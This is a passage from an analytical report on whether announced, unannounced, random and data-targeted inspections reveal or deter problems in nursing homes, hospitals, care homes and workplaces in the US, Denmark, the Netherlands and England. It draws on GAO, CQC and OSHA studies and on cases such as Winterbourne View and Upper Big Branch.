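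The 10 percent gain is probably more reliable than the figure of 886 lives. The paper's 95 percent interval of 841 to 930 lives comes from varying the parameters of the behavioural model and seems to leave out uncertainty about how strongly effort affects survival. The estimate of that effect has a standard error of about 15 percent, which alone would widen the range to roughly 600 to 1,150. An error in that estimate would change the totals for present and random timing in the same proportion, so the percentage gain would stay the same. The 886 also excludes lives saved because homes correct their deficiencies or because patients use published results to choose better homes.

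The law would not allow fully random timing. With one inspection every 53 weeks on average, each home would have about a 1.9 percent chance of being inspected in any week, and more than a quarter of the gaps between inspections would exceed the legal limit of 15 months. About half of the inspections would come within nine months of the previous one. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2009), CMS has said that it does not fund state agencies to inspect that early. A state could still spread its visits more widely between nine and 15 months, but the gain would be smaller than the model's 10 percent because homes would know that no inspection would come in the first nine months.

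### What a second team finds

All these quality estimates are based on the deficiencies that inspectors record. To check how much state teams leave out, CMS sends federal inspectors to reinspect some homes in what it calls comparative surveys. The law requires federal monitoring of at least 5 percent of the homes that each state inspects each year. CMS meets part of this requirement by having federal inspectors accompany state teams, but state inspectors may work more carefully when they are watched.

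In a second-look inspection, the federal team works independently and must finish within two months of the state's visit. CMS asks the team to come 10 to 30 working days after that visit, bring a similar number of inspectors and review at least half of the residents whose care the state team examined. If the federal team finds a deficiency that the state did not cite, it judges whether the state team had enough evidence to cite it at the time. For example, a problem affecting a resident who arrived between the two visits would not count as missed.

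From fiscal 2002 to 2007, about 15 percent of second looks found that the state team had missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that had harmed residents or put them in immediate danger. About 70 percent found at least one missed deficiency at the next level down, meaning one that could cause more than minimal harm. GAO's *Nursing Homes* reported in 2008 that state teams most often missed poor basic care, such as failures to provide enough food and drink or to prevent pressure sores.

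Both figures count an inspection once whether the state team missed one deficiency or ten, and they don't include how many the team found, so neither is the share of deficiencies that state teams missed. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010) also counts the missed deficiencies, which allows a better estimate. In 1,139 second looks from 2002 to 2008, federal inspectors identified 265 missed deficiencies that were serious and 2,853 at the next level down, or 0.23 and 2.5 per inspection.

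Estimating the share of deficiencies that state teams missed requires knowing how many they cited in the same homes, and that number is missing. If they cited roughly the later average of 5.5 per inspection, with about 5 percent of them serious, they would have missed about a third of all deficiencies and nearly half of the serious ones. They could miss that many serious deficiencies and still miss one in only 15 percent of inspections, because serious deficiencies are rare and most homes have none.

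This calculation combines figures from different years, and GAO warns that the homes were not a random sample, so the results do not represent all state inspections. If CMS chose worse homes than average, their state teams probably cited more than 5.5 deficiencies, and the true miss rate would be lower. The true rate could also be higher, because both teams can overlook the same problem. Homes are also still making extra effort in the weeks after the first inspection, so some problems may be gone before the federal team arrives.

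Comparisons between states are even weaker. In South Dakota, 5 of 14 second looks found serious deficiencies that inspectors had missed, while in six states none did. If every state had the same 14 percent chance of missing something serious in each inspection, a state with 14 second looks would still show no misses about 12 percent of the time, so several of the six records could be due to chance.

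The newest comparable national figures appear to be those for fiscal 2008, when 12.3 percent of second inspections found a serious deficiency that the first had missed and 74.8 percent found a missed lower-level one. Since 2002, the rate for serious deficiencies had varied between 11.1 and 17.5 percent without a clear trend, while the rate for lower-level ones had risen from 55 percent.

CMS still carries out second looks but has not published results that would update these figures. It changed its measure for fiscal 2023 to include all lower-level deficiencies, then decided not to score or report the results because it doubted the measure's validity, according to its *Fiscal Year 2023 (FY23) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Findings* (2024). In May 2026, CMS told state agencies that it would conduct fewer federal monitoring inspections that fiscal year because of the 2025 government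 shutdown, KFF reported.

### Why state teams miss deficiencies

In 2008, GAO asked state inspectors and their agencies' directors why teams failed to cite serious deficiencies or rated them too low. It received answers from 2,340 inspectors, 61 percent of those eligible, and from 50 directors. They described causes that keep inspectors from noticing a problem and others that keep a problem they have noticed out of the final record.

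Inexperience was one of the main reasons inspectors missed deficiencies. About 30 percent of inspectors had been in the job for less than two years, and nearly two-thirds of directors said inexperience at least sometimes led to missed or underrated deficiencies. Almost half of the directors said the same about lack of time. Forty-six percent of inspectors blamed the inspection method, and a common complaint was that it involved too many tasks. The federal guidance on each of two quality standards ran to more than 50 pages.

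Inspectors have to judge how serious a deficiency is when they record it. In the survey, 44 percent of directors said that confusion over the definition of "actual harm" contributed to underrating. One director did not know whether the definition covered dehydration that a hospital had successfully treated. Supervisors then review the findings, and 54 percent of inspectors said their supervisors at least sometimes removed a deficiency. Removing one may be right when the evidence is weak, but some inspectors said that supervisors did not understand the clinical issues.

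About a fifth of inspectors reported that their agency had a practice of not citing certain deficiencies, not citing them above a certain level, or letting homes fix them without a citation. In five states, more than 40 percent said so, but only four directors nationwide acknowledged such a practice. Inspectors may sometimes have inferred a rule when supervisors repeatedly deleted the same kind of finding. This would still affect the record because, according to one director, inspectors who are overruled may stop citing similar problems.

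Twelve directors reported pressure from homes, the industry or legislators, and seven of them said the pressure at least sometimes led to missed or underrated deficiencies. Officials in one state told GAO that legislators had turned up during inspections to question the inspectors. The same state abandoned one inspection because of pressure from the home and asked CMS to complete it. Federal inspectors did so six weeks later and found many of the same problems.

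Inspectors and directors may have misjudged how much each cause mattered, but some of their answers fit the second-look results. In the nine states where second looks most often found missed serious deficiencies, 24 percent of inspector posts were vacant, compared with 12 percent in the ten states with the best results. But chance probably put some states in the wrong group, and states with many vacancies may have had other problems too.

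In January 2000, CMS began requiring immediate sanctions for homes that inspectors cited for harming residents on two successive occasions. Nationally, citations for isolated cases of actual harm fell from about 10,000 in 1999 to 7,700 in 2000. GAO suggests that some states may have avoided citations that would lead to penalties, but the threat of sanctions may also have led homes to harm fewer residents.

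### Inspectors, backlogs and money

The shortage of inspectors later got worse. In 2008, a quarter of state agencies had vacancy rates above 19 percent. By May 2023, 32 agencies had rates of 20 percent or more, including nine at 50 percent or more, according to *Casey Unveils New Report Detailing Nursing Home Oversight Crisis*, the Senate Aging Committee's summary of a year-long investigation. Pennsylvania's agency offered new nurses $61,868 a year, while hospitals and other clinical employers in the state paid about $90,000 and sometimes added a $20,000 signing bonus.

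Homes waited longer as a result. In May 2023, 28 percent were overdue for a standard inspection, and one in nine had not had one for two years. The pandemic caused much of the backlog. In May 2021, 71 percent of homes had gone at least 16 months without a standard inspection (Senate Aging Committee, 2022).

Coverage had improved considerably by 2026. In data that KFF downloaded in June, 87 percent of homes had received a standard inspection within about 15 months. The last standard inspection was between January 2024 and February 2025 for another 10 percent, and before 2024 for the remaining 3 percent. Some states remained far behind. In Virginia, only 41.6 percent of homes had been inspected within the state's 15.9-month window, up from 26.5 percent in January 2026, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *Nursing Home Oversight Plan*. The state aimed to halve the number of overdue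 homes, then 170, by the start of 2027.

Better timing cannot make up for a large shortage of inspectors. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, a state system with a quarter fewer inspections saves about 225 fewer lives a year. Randomizing the timing of the remaining inspections saves only 74 of those lives.

A standard inspection by five people over 4.9 days takes 24.5 inspector-days, not counting travel, writing the report or return visits. Roughly 15,000 such inspections a year would require about 1,700 full-time inspectors for the on-site work alone. At Pennsylvania's starting salary for nurses, the on-site work for one inspection would cost about $7,000 in basic pay.

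The full cost per inspection is harder to establish. CMS spent about $397 million a year on inspecting and certifying health care providers from fiscal 2019 to 2022, and $407 million in 2023, according to *CMS Could Improve Oversight of States’ Use of Contract Surveyors* (2026), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Dividing the 2023 figure by 15,000 nursing homes gives about $27,000 per home, but the money also pays for complaint investigations and inspections of other providers, such as hospices, and states contribute funds of their own.

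Many states have hired private contractors to reduce their backlogs. Three national companies received more than $52 million for nursing home inspections between 2018 and the Senate investigation in 2023, and some contractors were also selling or marketing advice to health care providers. CMS hires some of the same companies for its second-look inspections. HHS OIG warns that this risks conflicts of interest, since a company could be checking its own staff's inspections. CMS could identify the state inspections done by contractors only by manually reviewing each one.

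## Hospitals and care homes in Denmark, the Netherlands and England: doing without surprise, or without the visit

More than 70 countries have hospital accreditation programmes, in which outside surveyors check whether a hospital meets set standards. Most programmes fix the visit six to 12 months ahead, whereas US nursing homes can only guess when inspectors will arrive. Denmark surveyed its hospitals every three years and told them in advance. Danish doctors complained that preparing for these visits took time away from patients, and in 2014 the national accreditation institute decided to test whether it should stop announcing them.

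### The Danish hospital trial

In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 of Denmark's public hospitals to take part. They randomly assigned the 23 that agreed, 12 to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one.

Hospitals that knew they were in the unannounced group would have been on the alert, so the researchers misled them. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with its managers and let it assume the survey would start two days before. Surveyors arrived when expected at the hospitals in the announced group and about three months early at the other 12.

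A nurse and a doctor spent two days in each hospital and reported to its managers on the third. In every department they visited, they scored the same 113 indicators, on topics such as organisation, patient identification and safe surgery. This produced 16,202 usable measurements, or about 700 per hospital. Surveyors found full compliance in 96.0 percent of measurements on unannounced visits and 96.5 percent on announced ones. After adjusting for differences between indicators, compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower on unannounced visits, which was not statistically significant (the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). There was also no clear difference in compliance with standards critical to patient safety.

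### How much the trial can rule out

The gap looks tiny partly because failures were rare. Surveyors found failures in 3.5 percent of measurements on announced visits, so another 0.6 percentage points would mean 17 percent more failures. That is close to the 21 percent more demerits that surprise produced in Las Vegas restaurants. The interval extends to about 70 percent more failures on unannounced visits. The trial, which Ehlers and colleagues designed to detect a doubling, is therefore good evidence against one, but it can't rule out an effect as large as those in the Los Angeles and Las Vegas studies.

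It also had less statistical power than planned. Measurements from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so 700 of them carry less information than 700 from different hospitals. The intra-cluster correlation, a measure of this resemblance, was 0.11 instead of the 0.01 the researchers had assumed. By the standard formula, the 16,202 measurements were therefore equivalent to about 200 independent ones instead of the expected 2,000. The published interval is narrower than 200 independent measurements would imply, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

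A more basic problem is that the scores had no consequences for the hospitals. The researchers had agreed not to publish them or let them affect accreditation, so managers in the announced group had no formal reason to prepare. They may have treated the trial as a chance to avoid work that many doctors already resented. The researchers could not confirm rumours that hospitals had agreed to do nothing. Hospitals in the unannounced group expected surveyors in three months and may have started preparing. Both effects would make the groups more alike.

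The trial is therefore weak evidence about settings with penalties. A restaurant can lose its grade and a US nursing home can face sanctions, so both have a reason to prepare that the Danish hospitals lacked. In Finnish food plants, 16.2 percent of unannounced inspections ended in a grade C, compared with 6.5 percent of announced ones, according to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*. The two kinds of inspection may have covered different plants, however. An Australian pilot that Ehlers and colleagues cite also suggested that more health organisations would fail accreditation if they had only short notice.

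A single round of visits also could not measure deterrence. Supporters of unannounced surveys hope that hospitals will meet the standards all year if a visit could come at any time, but no Danish hospital had worked under such a system. The trial did weaken the objection that surprise visits are impractical. Surveyors who arrived unannounced reported that they had enough time and no trouble finding the staff and records they needed, and hospital employees reacted well.

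### Surprise visits to Dutch nursing homes

Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013), in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, reviewed the scientific literature on unannounced inspections in health care and found only three relevant articles. They then compared visits with and without notice in Dutch nursing homes, where inspectors made the unannounced visit first.

The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones. This is a little surprising given the order of the visits, because homes could fix problems after the first one, which should have made the unannounced visits look more effective. But inspectors may have known where to look the second time. Klerks and colleagues concluded that unannounced visits gave better insight into the care residents received and reduced the burden on homes, while announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised.

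Both conclusions can be true if many of the risks inspectors score change slowly. Dutch inspectors check things like care plans, medication safety and staff training. A home can't retrain its nurses in an afternoon, but its staff can more easily be friendlier and more attentive to residents for a day.

A provider can also prepare without knowing the date. The Dutch care provider Careyn wrote a script for inspection visits, which the government discussed in answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Careyn said the script was meant to help visits run smoothly, for example by having the relevant documents ready when inspectors arrived. The inspectorate said the script did not hinder its work.

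Unannounced visits also don't make inspectors' judgements more consistent. Tuijn (2014), in *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors*, found that Dutch inspectors systematically differed in how they judged similar institutions and tended to be more positive than the inspectorate's standards allowed. The inspectorate nevertheless made unannounced visits its general practice, though it announces upcoming rounds of inspections on a particular theme, according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*.

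### Mystery shoppers in care homes

Dutch politicians also wanted the inspectorate to send in mystery shoppers, whom it called mystery guests. In 2011 and 2012 it paid a consultancy to visit 22 care homes covertly. Two women asked staff to show them around, saying that a niece had asked them to look at the home. They sometimes changed the niece's illness to suit the home. They stayed two to three hours and scored each home out of five, guided by whether they would want their own mother to live there.

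*Dichterbij de dagelijkse praktijk?* (Paul and Adams, 2013) compared the guests' reports on 11 of the homes with those of inspectors who had visited within the previous two years. The table shows three of these homes.

| Guests' score | What the guests criticised | What inspectors criticised |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Shared bathrooms, little daylight, outdoor space | Care plans, staffing, medication safety, hygiene |
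| 3.5 | Signs, lighting, atmosphere in the corridors | Care plans, food and drink, incontinence care |
| 2 | Dirty bathrooms, holes in a wall, untidy storerooms | Fall prevention, medication safety, care of residents with behavioural problems |

The home with the best score had problems with medicines and hygiene that could have harmed residents. The guests could hardly have noticed the medication problem, because a visitor can't ask for a resident's care plan, open the medicine store or enter a locked ward. They did see some things that matter for safety, such as a broken wheelchair lift that nobody took responsibility for, but these were scattered through long descriptions of furniture, gardens and conversations. Adams, Paul and colleagues (2015) report in *The use of mystery guests by the Dutch Health Inspectorate* that inspectors did not use the information.

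The inspectorate tried again in 2014 with more structure. It selected and trained 11 mystery guests, five from its own office staff and six from a Protestant association for older people, and gave them four topics: atmosphere, staff, daytime activities and risks. They made 20 visits to homes the inspectorate considered high-risk. In *Mystery Guests 2*, Stoopendaal compared their reports with the inspectors' and interviewed both groups.

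This time the findings went into the inspection reports, and each home took an inspector about two extra hours. Politicians had wanted stricter supervision, but the guests' observations usually made the reports milder. Many of the guests had expected worse and came away with a better opinion of elderly care. The guests sometimes gave inspectors a lead worth following, but did not change the inspectorate's overall judgement of a home.

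Stoopendaal found no added benefit from mystery guests arriving unannounced, since most of the inspectorate's own visits to care homes already were. The guests also learned less about residents' experience than the inspectorate had hoped. They were not present when staff washed, fed or medicated anyone, and saw roughly what a visiting relative sees. Unlike a mystery shopper in a bank, who receives the service under test, they watched other people receive it, mostly in the public rooms. Covert visits might still deter poor treatment, because any visitor could be a mystery guest, but the pilot did not measure this.

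### England's attempt to predict bad hospitals

English hospitals have prepared for inspectors too. A person interviewed for *Accounting for failure* described hospitals "rolling out the red carpet" and sending less presentable people on leave for the day. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, used unannounced visits partly to counter this. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which replaced it in 2009, also had to decide where to send inspectors. In 2015 it had about 1,400 inspectors for more than 49,000 locations, including hospitals, care homes and dental practices.

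The CQC has a legal duty to base its inspections on intelligence and risk, according to *Wisdom of patients*. In 2013 it introduced Intelligent Monitoring, a statistical tool for NHS trusts, the public bodies that each run one or more hospitals. The tool combined about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and reports from whistleblowers. Each indicator scored 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk:

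risk score = total points ÷ (2 × number of indicators)

A trust with 150 indicators, six showing risk and three showing elevated risk, would score 12 points out of a possible 300, or 4 percent. This would put it in the fourth of six bands. The first band, for the highest risk, began at 7 percent.

The CQC had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, so researchers could check the predictions. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors and clinicians later gave in 103 inspections. It counted the two lower ratings, "requires improvement" and "inadequate", as poor performance.

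| Predicted risk | Inspections | Poor ratings | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (bands 1–3) | 50 | 39 | 78% |
| Low (bands 4–6) | 53 | 43 | 81% |

Trusts that the tool classified as low-risk did slightly worse than the others. Its classification was right 47.6 percent of the time, while calling every trust poor would have been right 80 percent of the time.

The tool did a little better at finding the worst trusts. Inspectors rated 13 inadequate, and six of these were among the 27 in the highest risk band. The CQC would have found between three and four, on average, in 27 inspections picked at random, so the improvement could be due to chance. A regulator that visited only the highest band would also have missed seven of the 13. By the measures used for New York's illegal conversions, targeting would have raised the share of visits that found an inadequate trust from 13 to 22 percent,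 with a detection rate of 46 percent.

Equal weights could explain the poor results, because a strong warning sign counts no more than a weak one. Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, therefore used a statistical model to estimate the weights. They fitted it to the half of the trusts that the CQC inspected first and used it to predict the ratings of the other half. The model matched every rating in the first half but only 24 percent in the second, about what chance would produce. With 57 indicators and only about 60 trusts, it could fit the first half perfectly without finding a pattern that held for other trusts. The researchers also tried machine learning, without success.

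Neither study shows that hospital data are useless, because most figures were averages for a whole trust and could hide a dangerous ward in an otherwise good hospital. The studies also treat inspectors' ratings as the truth. If English inspectors disagreed with each other as much as Tuijn found Dutch ones did, even excellent indicators would predict their ratings badly. But a regulator that uses data to decide which places can go without a visit needs evidence that the data identify safe places, and there was none for this tool. Griffiths and colleagues suggested that the CQC should keep inspecting every trust in turn or choose some at random, even if that meant longer gaps between visits.

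The CQC had already begun replacing Intelligent Monitoring when Allen and colleagues published, so the results don't directly apply to its later tools. They are still a reason for caution about care homes and home care, for which the CQC has much less data than for hospitals.

### Fewer assessments, and a target to recover

In 2019 the CQC assessed and rated 15,757 locations of all kinds. The number fell to 6,484 in 2023 and 3,253 in 2024, a drop of 79 percent in five years, according to *CQC inspection numbers* (2026) by the law firm RWK Goodman.

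In April 2025 the CQC set a target of publishing 9,000 assessments by September 2026, or 500 a month, which is 38 percent of the 2019 rate. It had published 4,308 by late December (CQC, 2025). CQC's *Quarterly update* (2026), a February letter to Parliament, reported a total of 5,401 and an upcoming trial of AI note-taking with 30 inspectors to speed up the work.

The CQC passed 9,000 assessments ahead of the deadline. *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services* reports more than 9,646 completed by 27 August 2026. The original target was for published assessments, so some of the reports may not have been public yet. The total is about 570 a month, still less than half the 2019 rate.

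Of England's 13,475 registered care homes, 5,429 (40 percent) had no full inspection between the end of February 2021 and 1 March 2026, according to *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (Eichler, 2026). The figures come from Kevin Groombridge, chief executive of Care Inspections UK. The share was 29 percent in London and 87 percent in Windsor and Maidenhead. By comparison, most US nursing homes had received a standard inspection within about 15 months.

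The CQC replied that it monitors services continuously between inspections and concentrates on those with the highest risk. If the monitoring works, the 5,429 homes should be safer than average, and a five-year gap would matter less. But only visits to some of these homes could show whether it does, as with the addresses that New York's model ranked low.

A new kind of inspection could provide part of that check. The Care Home Environment's *CQC to introduce 'Return to Good' assessments for care homes* describes targeted assessments of services that are rated "good" and, judging by the data, appear to still deserve it. If the CQC published how often inspectors lowered the rating, readers could see how far its data can be trusted for such services. But these assessments also helped the CQC towards its target of 9,000, and a target that counts every assessment equally gives a regulator some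 reason to choose the easier ones.

Coverage is even thinner for care in people's own homes. *Unseen & Unrated* (Townson, 2026), a report for the Homecare Association, a trade body, analysed CQC data on 14,597 services that provide home care and other support in the community. In May 2026, 36.9 percent had never been assessed, and another 46.6 percent had a rating at least four years old. The CQC had been rating about 78 of these services a month, rising to almost 96 in early 2026. It would need to rate about 406 a month to cover each one every three years.

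The CQC gave one of its two lower ratings to 24 percent of the community services it rated in the past year, compared with 12 percent across all ratings since 2016. It now goes first to services it considers risky, so the higher share doesn't mean that quality has halved.

### Covert filming at Winterbourne View

Some failures stay hidden even when inspectors visit. *Using quality indicators to predict inspection ratings* lists the abuse of patients at Winterbourne View among the scandals that put the CQC under pressure in its first years. Winterbourne View was a private hospital near Bristol for people with learning disabilities and autism. In 2011 a reporter for the BBC programme *Panorama* took a job there as a support worker and spent five weeks filming with a hidden camera. The film showed staff slapping and taunting patients and pinning them to the floor. Earlier inspections had missed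 the abuse. Eleven staff members later pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and six went to prison.

An unannounced visit would probably not have caught the abuse, because staff can stop hitting a patient as soon as an inspector shows identification. A mystery guest spending a few hours in the public rooms would have had little more chance of seeing it. The reporter worked beside the abusers long enough that they behaved normally, and the camera produced a record that did not depend on anyone's notes or on a supervisor's willingness to keep a finding in the report.

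Five weeks of full-time work is about 25 working days, close to the 24.5 inspector-days that a standard US nursing home inspection takes on site. Preparation, legal advice and reviewing the film would take more time. Covert filming also has drawbacks that an inspection does not: it records vulnerable people who have not agreed to it, and an undercover worker may have to watch abuse continue while gathering evidence.

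*Panorama* chose the hospital because a former senior nurse there had reported the abuse to managers and to the CQC, which did not follow up the warning, and then went to the BBC. The case therefore does not show how often covert workers would find abuse elsewhere. The CQC could also have started by calling the nurse back, which would have cost much less than an undercover investigation.

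## Workplaces: rare inspections and their effect on injuries

US nursing homes usually get a standard inspection every year or so, but most other workplaces can go decades without one. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year. OSHA has chosen some of the inspected workplaces at random, so researchers can measure whether inspections prevent injuries instead of just counting the violations inspectors record.

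### How OSHA inspects

OSHA enforces the rules directly in 29 states, and the other 21 have their own agencies. Its inspectors respond first to imminent dangers, then to deaths and other serious accidents, then to worker complaints and referrals from other agencies. They use the remaining time for programmed inspections, which OSHA plans in advance and aims at dangerous industries or particular hazards. At warehouses and online retailers, 82 percent of inspections between October 2016 and December 2021 were unprogrammed, according to *COVID-19* (2023), a warehouse safety audit by the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General.

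OSHA carried out 17,170 programmed inspections across all industries in fiscal 2024, about half of its total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026). That implies about 34,000 inspections, or roughly 40 for each of the 850 or so federal inspectors OSHA had that year.

Inspectors normally arrive without notice, walk through the site looking for hazards and then discuss what they found with managers and sometimes workers. If they found violations, OSHA issues a citation a few weeks later, typically with a fine. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes it a crime to give advance notice of an inspection without authorisation, with a maximum penalty of six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. This may discourage officials from leaking the date, but it is harder to stop a company from spreading the word once inspectors arrive,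 which can give other parts of a large site time to prepare.

### Warnings at the Upper Big Branch mine

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Mines have their own federal regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), and their own ban on giving advance notice of inspections. MSHA's investigation found that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely broken this ban.

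*Massey Warning System Kept Miners a Step Ahead of Inspectors* (Claims Journal, 2015) reports a former dispatcher's testimony at the trial of Massey's former chief executive. As soon as an inspector arrived on the property, a guard called the dispatcher, who immediately paged the crews underground. Miners then had time to fix or hide hazards while the inspector traveled to where they were working. The company also changed the ventilation in areas that inspectors planned to visit.

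The inspectors had kept the date secret, but phone calls warned people underground while the inspectors were on their way through the mine. Restaurants in Las Vegas got a similar warning, without anyone having to organise it, when an inspector started with a neighbouring kitchen. A mine inspection team could leave someone by the phones while the others went underground, but that person would have to be there before the first call.

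MSHA's other sources of information were no better. The company recorded some hazards in a private set of books but not in the official set that inspectors could read. In 2009 the mine had twice as many accidents as it reported. Although MSHA had an anonymous hotline, no miner had complained to the agency about conditions underground for about four years. Miners testified that managers had threatened people who raised safety concerns.

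The warnings don't explain everything that went wrong. Coal dust, which fuelled the explosion, had built up over days, weeks and months, so crews could hardly have cleared it away while an inspector travelled through the mine. Even the official books listed hazards that the company had not corrected. MSHA, which investigated the disaster, had also inspected the mine beforehand, so it had some reason to emphasise the company's deception.

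### Random inspections in California

Ordinary records make it hard to tell whether inspections make workplaces safer, because inspectors often visit after an accident, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone inspects. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 workplaces that the agency had not inspected. The researchers paired each inspected workplace with the uninspected one in the same industry and region that was closest in number of employees.

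The study measured injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find gaps in these logs and order employers to fill them in, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even if fewer people are hurt. Levine (2012) gave an example from the late 1980s in testimony to Congress about the study. After OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled.

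Inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent. The decline in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers found no sign that inspections led to job losses. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employment was an estimated 2.7 percent higher at inspected firms, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 percent lower to 5.8 percent higher, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales is much less precise and does not rule out a fall of more than 8 percent.

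Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the agency had drawn at random but not the full list it had drawn from, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves. That group may include firms the agency selected but inspectors chose not to visit. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes serious bias less likely.

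An average effect near zero can also combine gains at some firms with losses at others. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar plants that were inspected but not fined. Plants fined less than $100 per worker later had about 5 percent more employment and half as many closures. After higher fines, employment fell by about 1 percent and the probability of closure rose by 70 percent, though from a low level. Watson argues that small fines often concern hazards that are cheap to fix, and that fixing them can benefit a firm whose managers had wrongly thought it wasn't worth the money.

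### How many injuries an inspection prevents

A later study had the full list that the California researchers lacked. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA ran a programme called Site-Specific Targeting. In most of those years, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. If a local office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect.

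*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lists from 2001 to 2010 and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The study valued the benefit of each inspection at about $125,000, roughly 35 times its cost to OSHA, according to a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

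The raw difference was smaller, with only about 3.5 percent fewer serious injuries at the workplaces the software had selected than at the rest. But inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces, and within four years they had visited 28 percent of the others under the same programme. Averaged over the period, the share of workplaces inspected was only about 50 percentage points higher in the selected group. Dividing 3.5 percent by that gap gives about 7 percent per inspection, fairly close to the published 9 percent.

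The trial's funder was more cautious. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports a 4 percent reduction in injuries, or 0.8 per inspection, without adjusting for later inspections in the comparison group. It calls the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This analysis covered the inspection year and the next three. When the researchers later added a fourth follow-up year to gain statistical power, their estimate became just statistically significant.

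Even the lower estimate makes inspections look worthwhile. Johnson and colleagues estimate in an online appendix that a serious injury has a social cost of about $53,500, so preventing 0.8 of them would be worth about $43,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. But neither this ratio nor the published one subtracts what employers spend on fixing hazards, so both show the return on OSHA's budget rather than the overall net benefit.

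### Choosing workplaces by their injuries

OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate from two years earlier. Some workplaces with high rates had probably just had a bad year and would have improved anyway. Johnson and colleagues estimated how many injuries the same number of inspections would have prevented if OSHA had chosen the workplaces differently.

| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
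|---|---|
| Actual programme | 1.0 |
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 |
| Largest reduction predicted by machine learning | 2.2 |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024) estimates that the most effective rule for choosing which workplaces to inspect could have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over a decade. Choosing them by their injuries over four years would have achieved three-quarters of that gain, and this method needs no machine learning and is easy to explain to employers.

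These predictions worked much better than the risk scores for English hospitals, which failed to predict inspectors' ratings. The model explained about 68 percent of the variation in later injury counts at workplaces that OSHA had not selected. Some of that must reflect size, because a site with 2,000 workers will usually have more injuries than one with 50. Size may also account for part of the gain from better targeting. The model ranks workplaces by their number of injuries, while OSHA used the rate per 100 workers, so using the model would send inspectors to larger sites. If larger sites take longer to inspect, OSHA could not make as many visits with the same staff.

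The estimates also assume that employers would not behave differently under the new rules. To check this, Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoffs for OSHA's lists. Those just above were about 30 percentage points more likely to get an inspection that year or the next. But among workplaces that inspectors did not visit, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards.

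This is weak evidence about deterrence, because employers didn't know they were on a list until an inspector arrived, so they couldn't respond to the threat beforehand. If OSHA published a new rule for choosing workplaces, those unlikely to be inspected under it might relax, as kitchens in Maricopa County seem to have done when surprise visits stopped. OSHA could limit this by continuing to choose some workplaces at random.

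### Injuries that employers don't report

Any of these rules would depend on employers reporting their injuries, and many do not. The Labor Department's inspector general found that 59 percent of establishments failed to submit their annual injury summaries in 2016–2020, according to AIHA's *Office of Inspector General Outlines “Significant Challenges” for OSHA, MSHA* (2026). OSHA could not always tell which establishments had to report, so it could not remind them or cite them for not reporting.

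A workplace that reports only some of its injuries is harder to spot than one that sends nothing. In 2008, a workplace needed a rate of at least 7 injuries per 100 workers that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer to get on the secondary list, and at least 11 for the primary one. If a factory with a rate of 12 reported only half its injuries, as Upper Big Branch did with its accidents, it would miss both cutoffs. (A second measure, which counted only injuries causing days away from work, might still put it on a list.)

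As a partial safeguard, OSHA each year added to the targeting programme some workplaces that had not answered its survey or had reported very low injury rates, so that inspectors could check whether the data were reliable. OSHA's own audits found little misreporting in the survey. But those audits compared employers' answers with the logs kept on site, so they could miss injuries that workers had never reported or that employers had left out of both.

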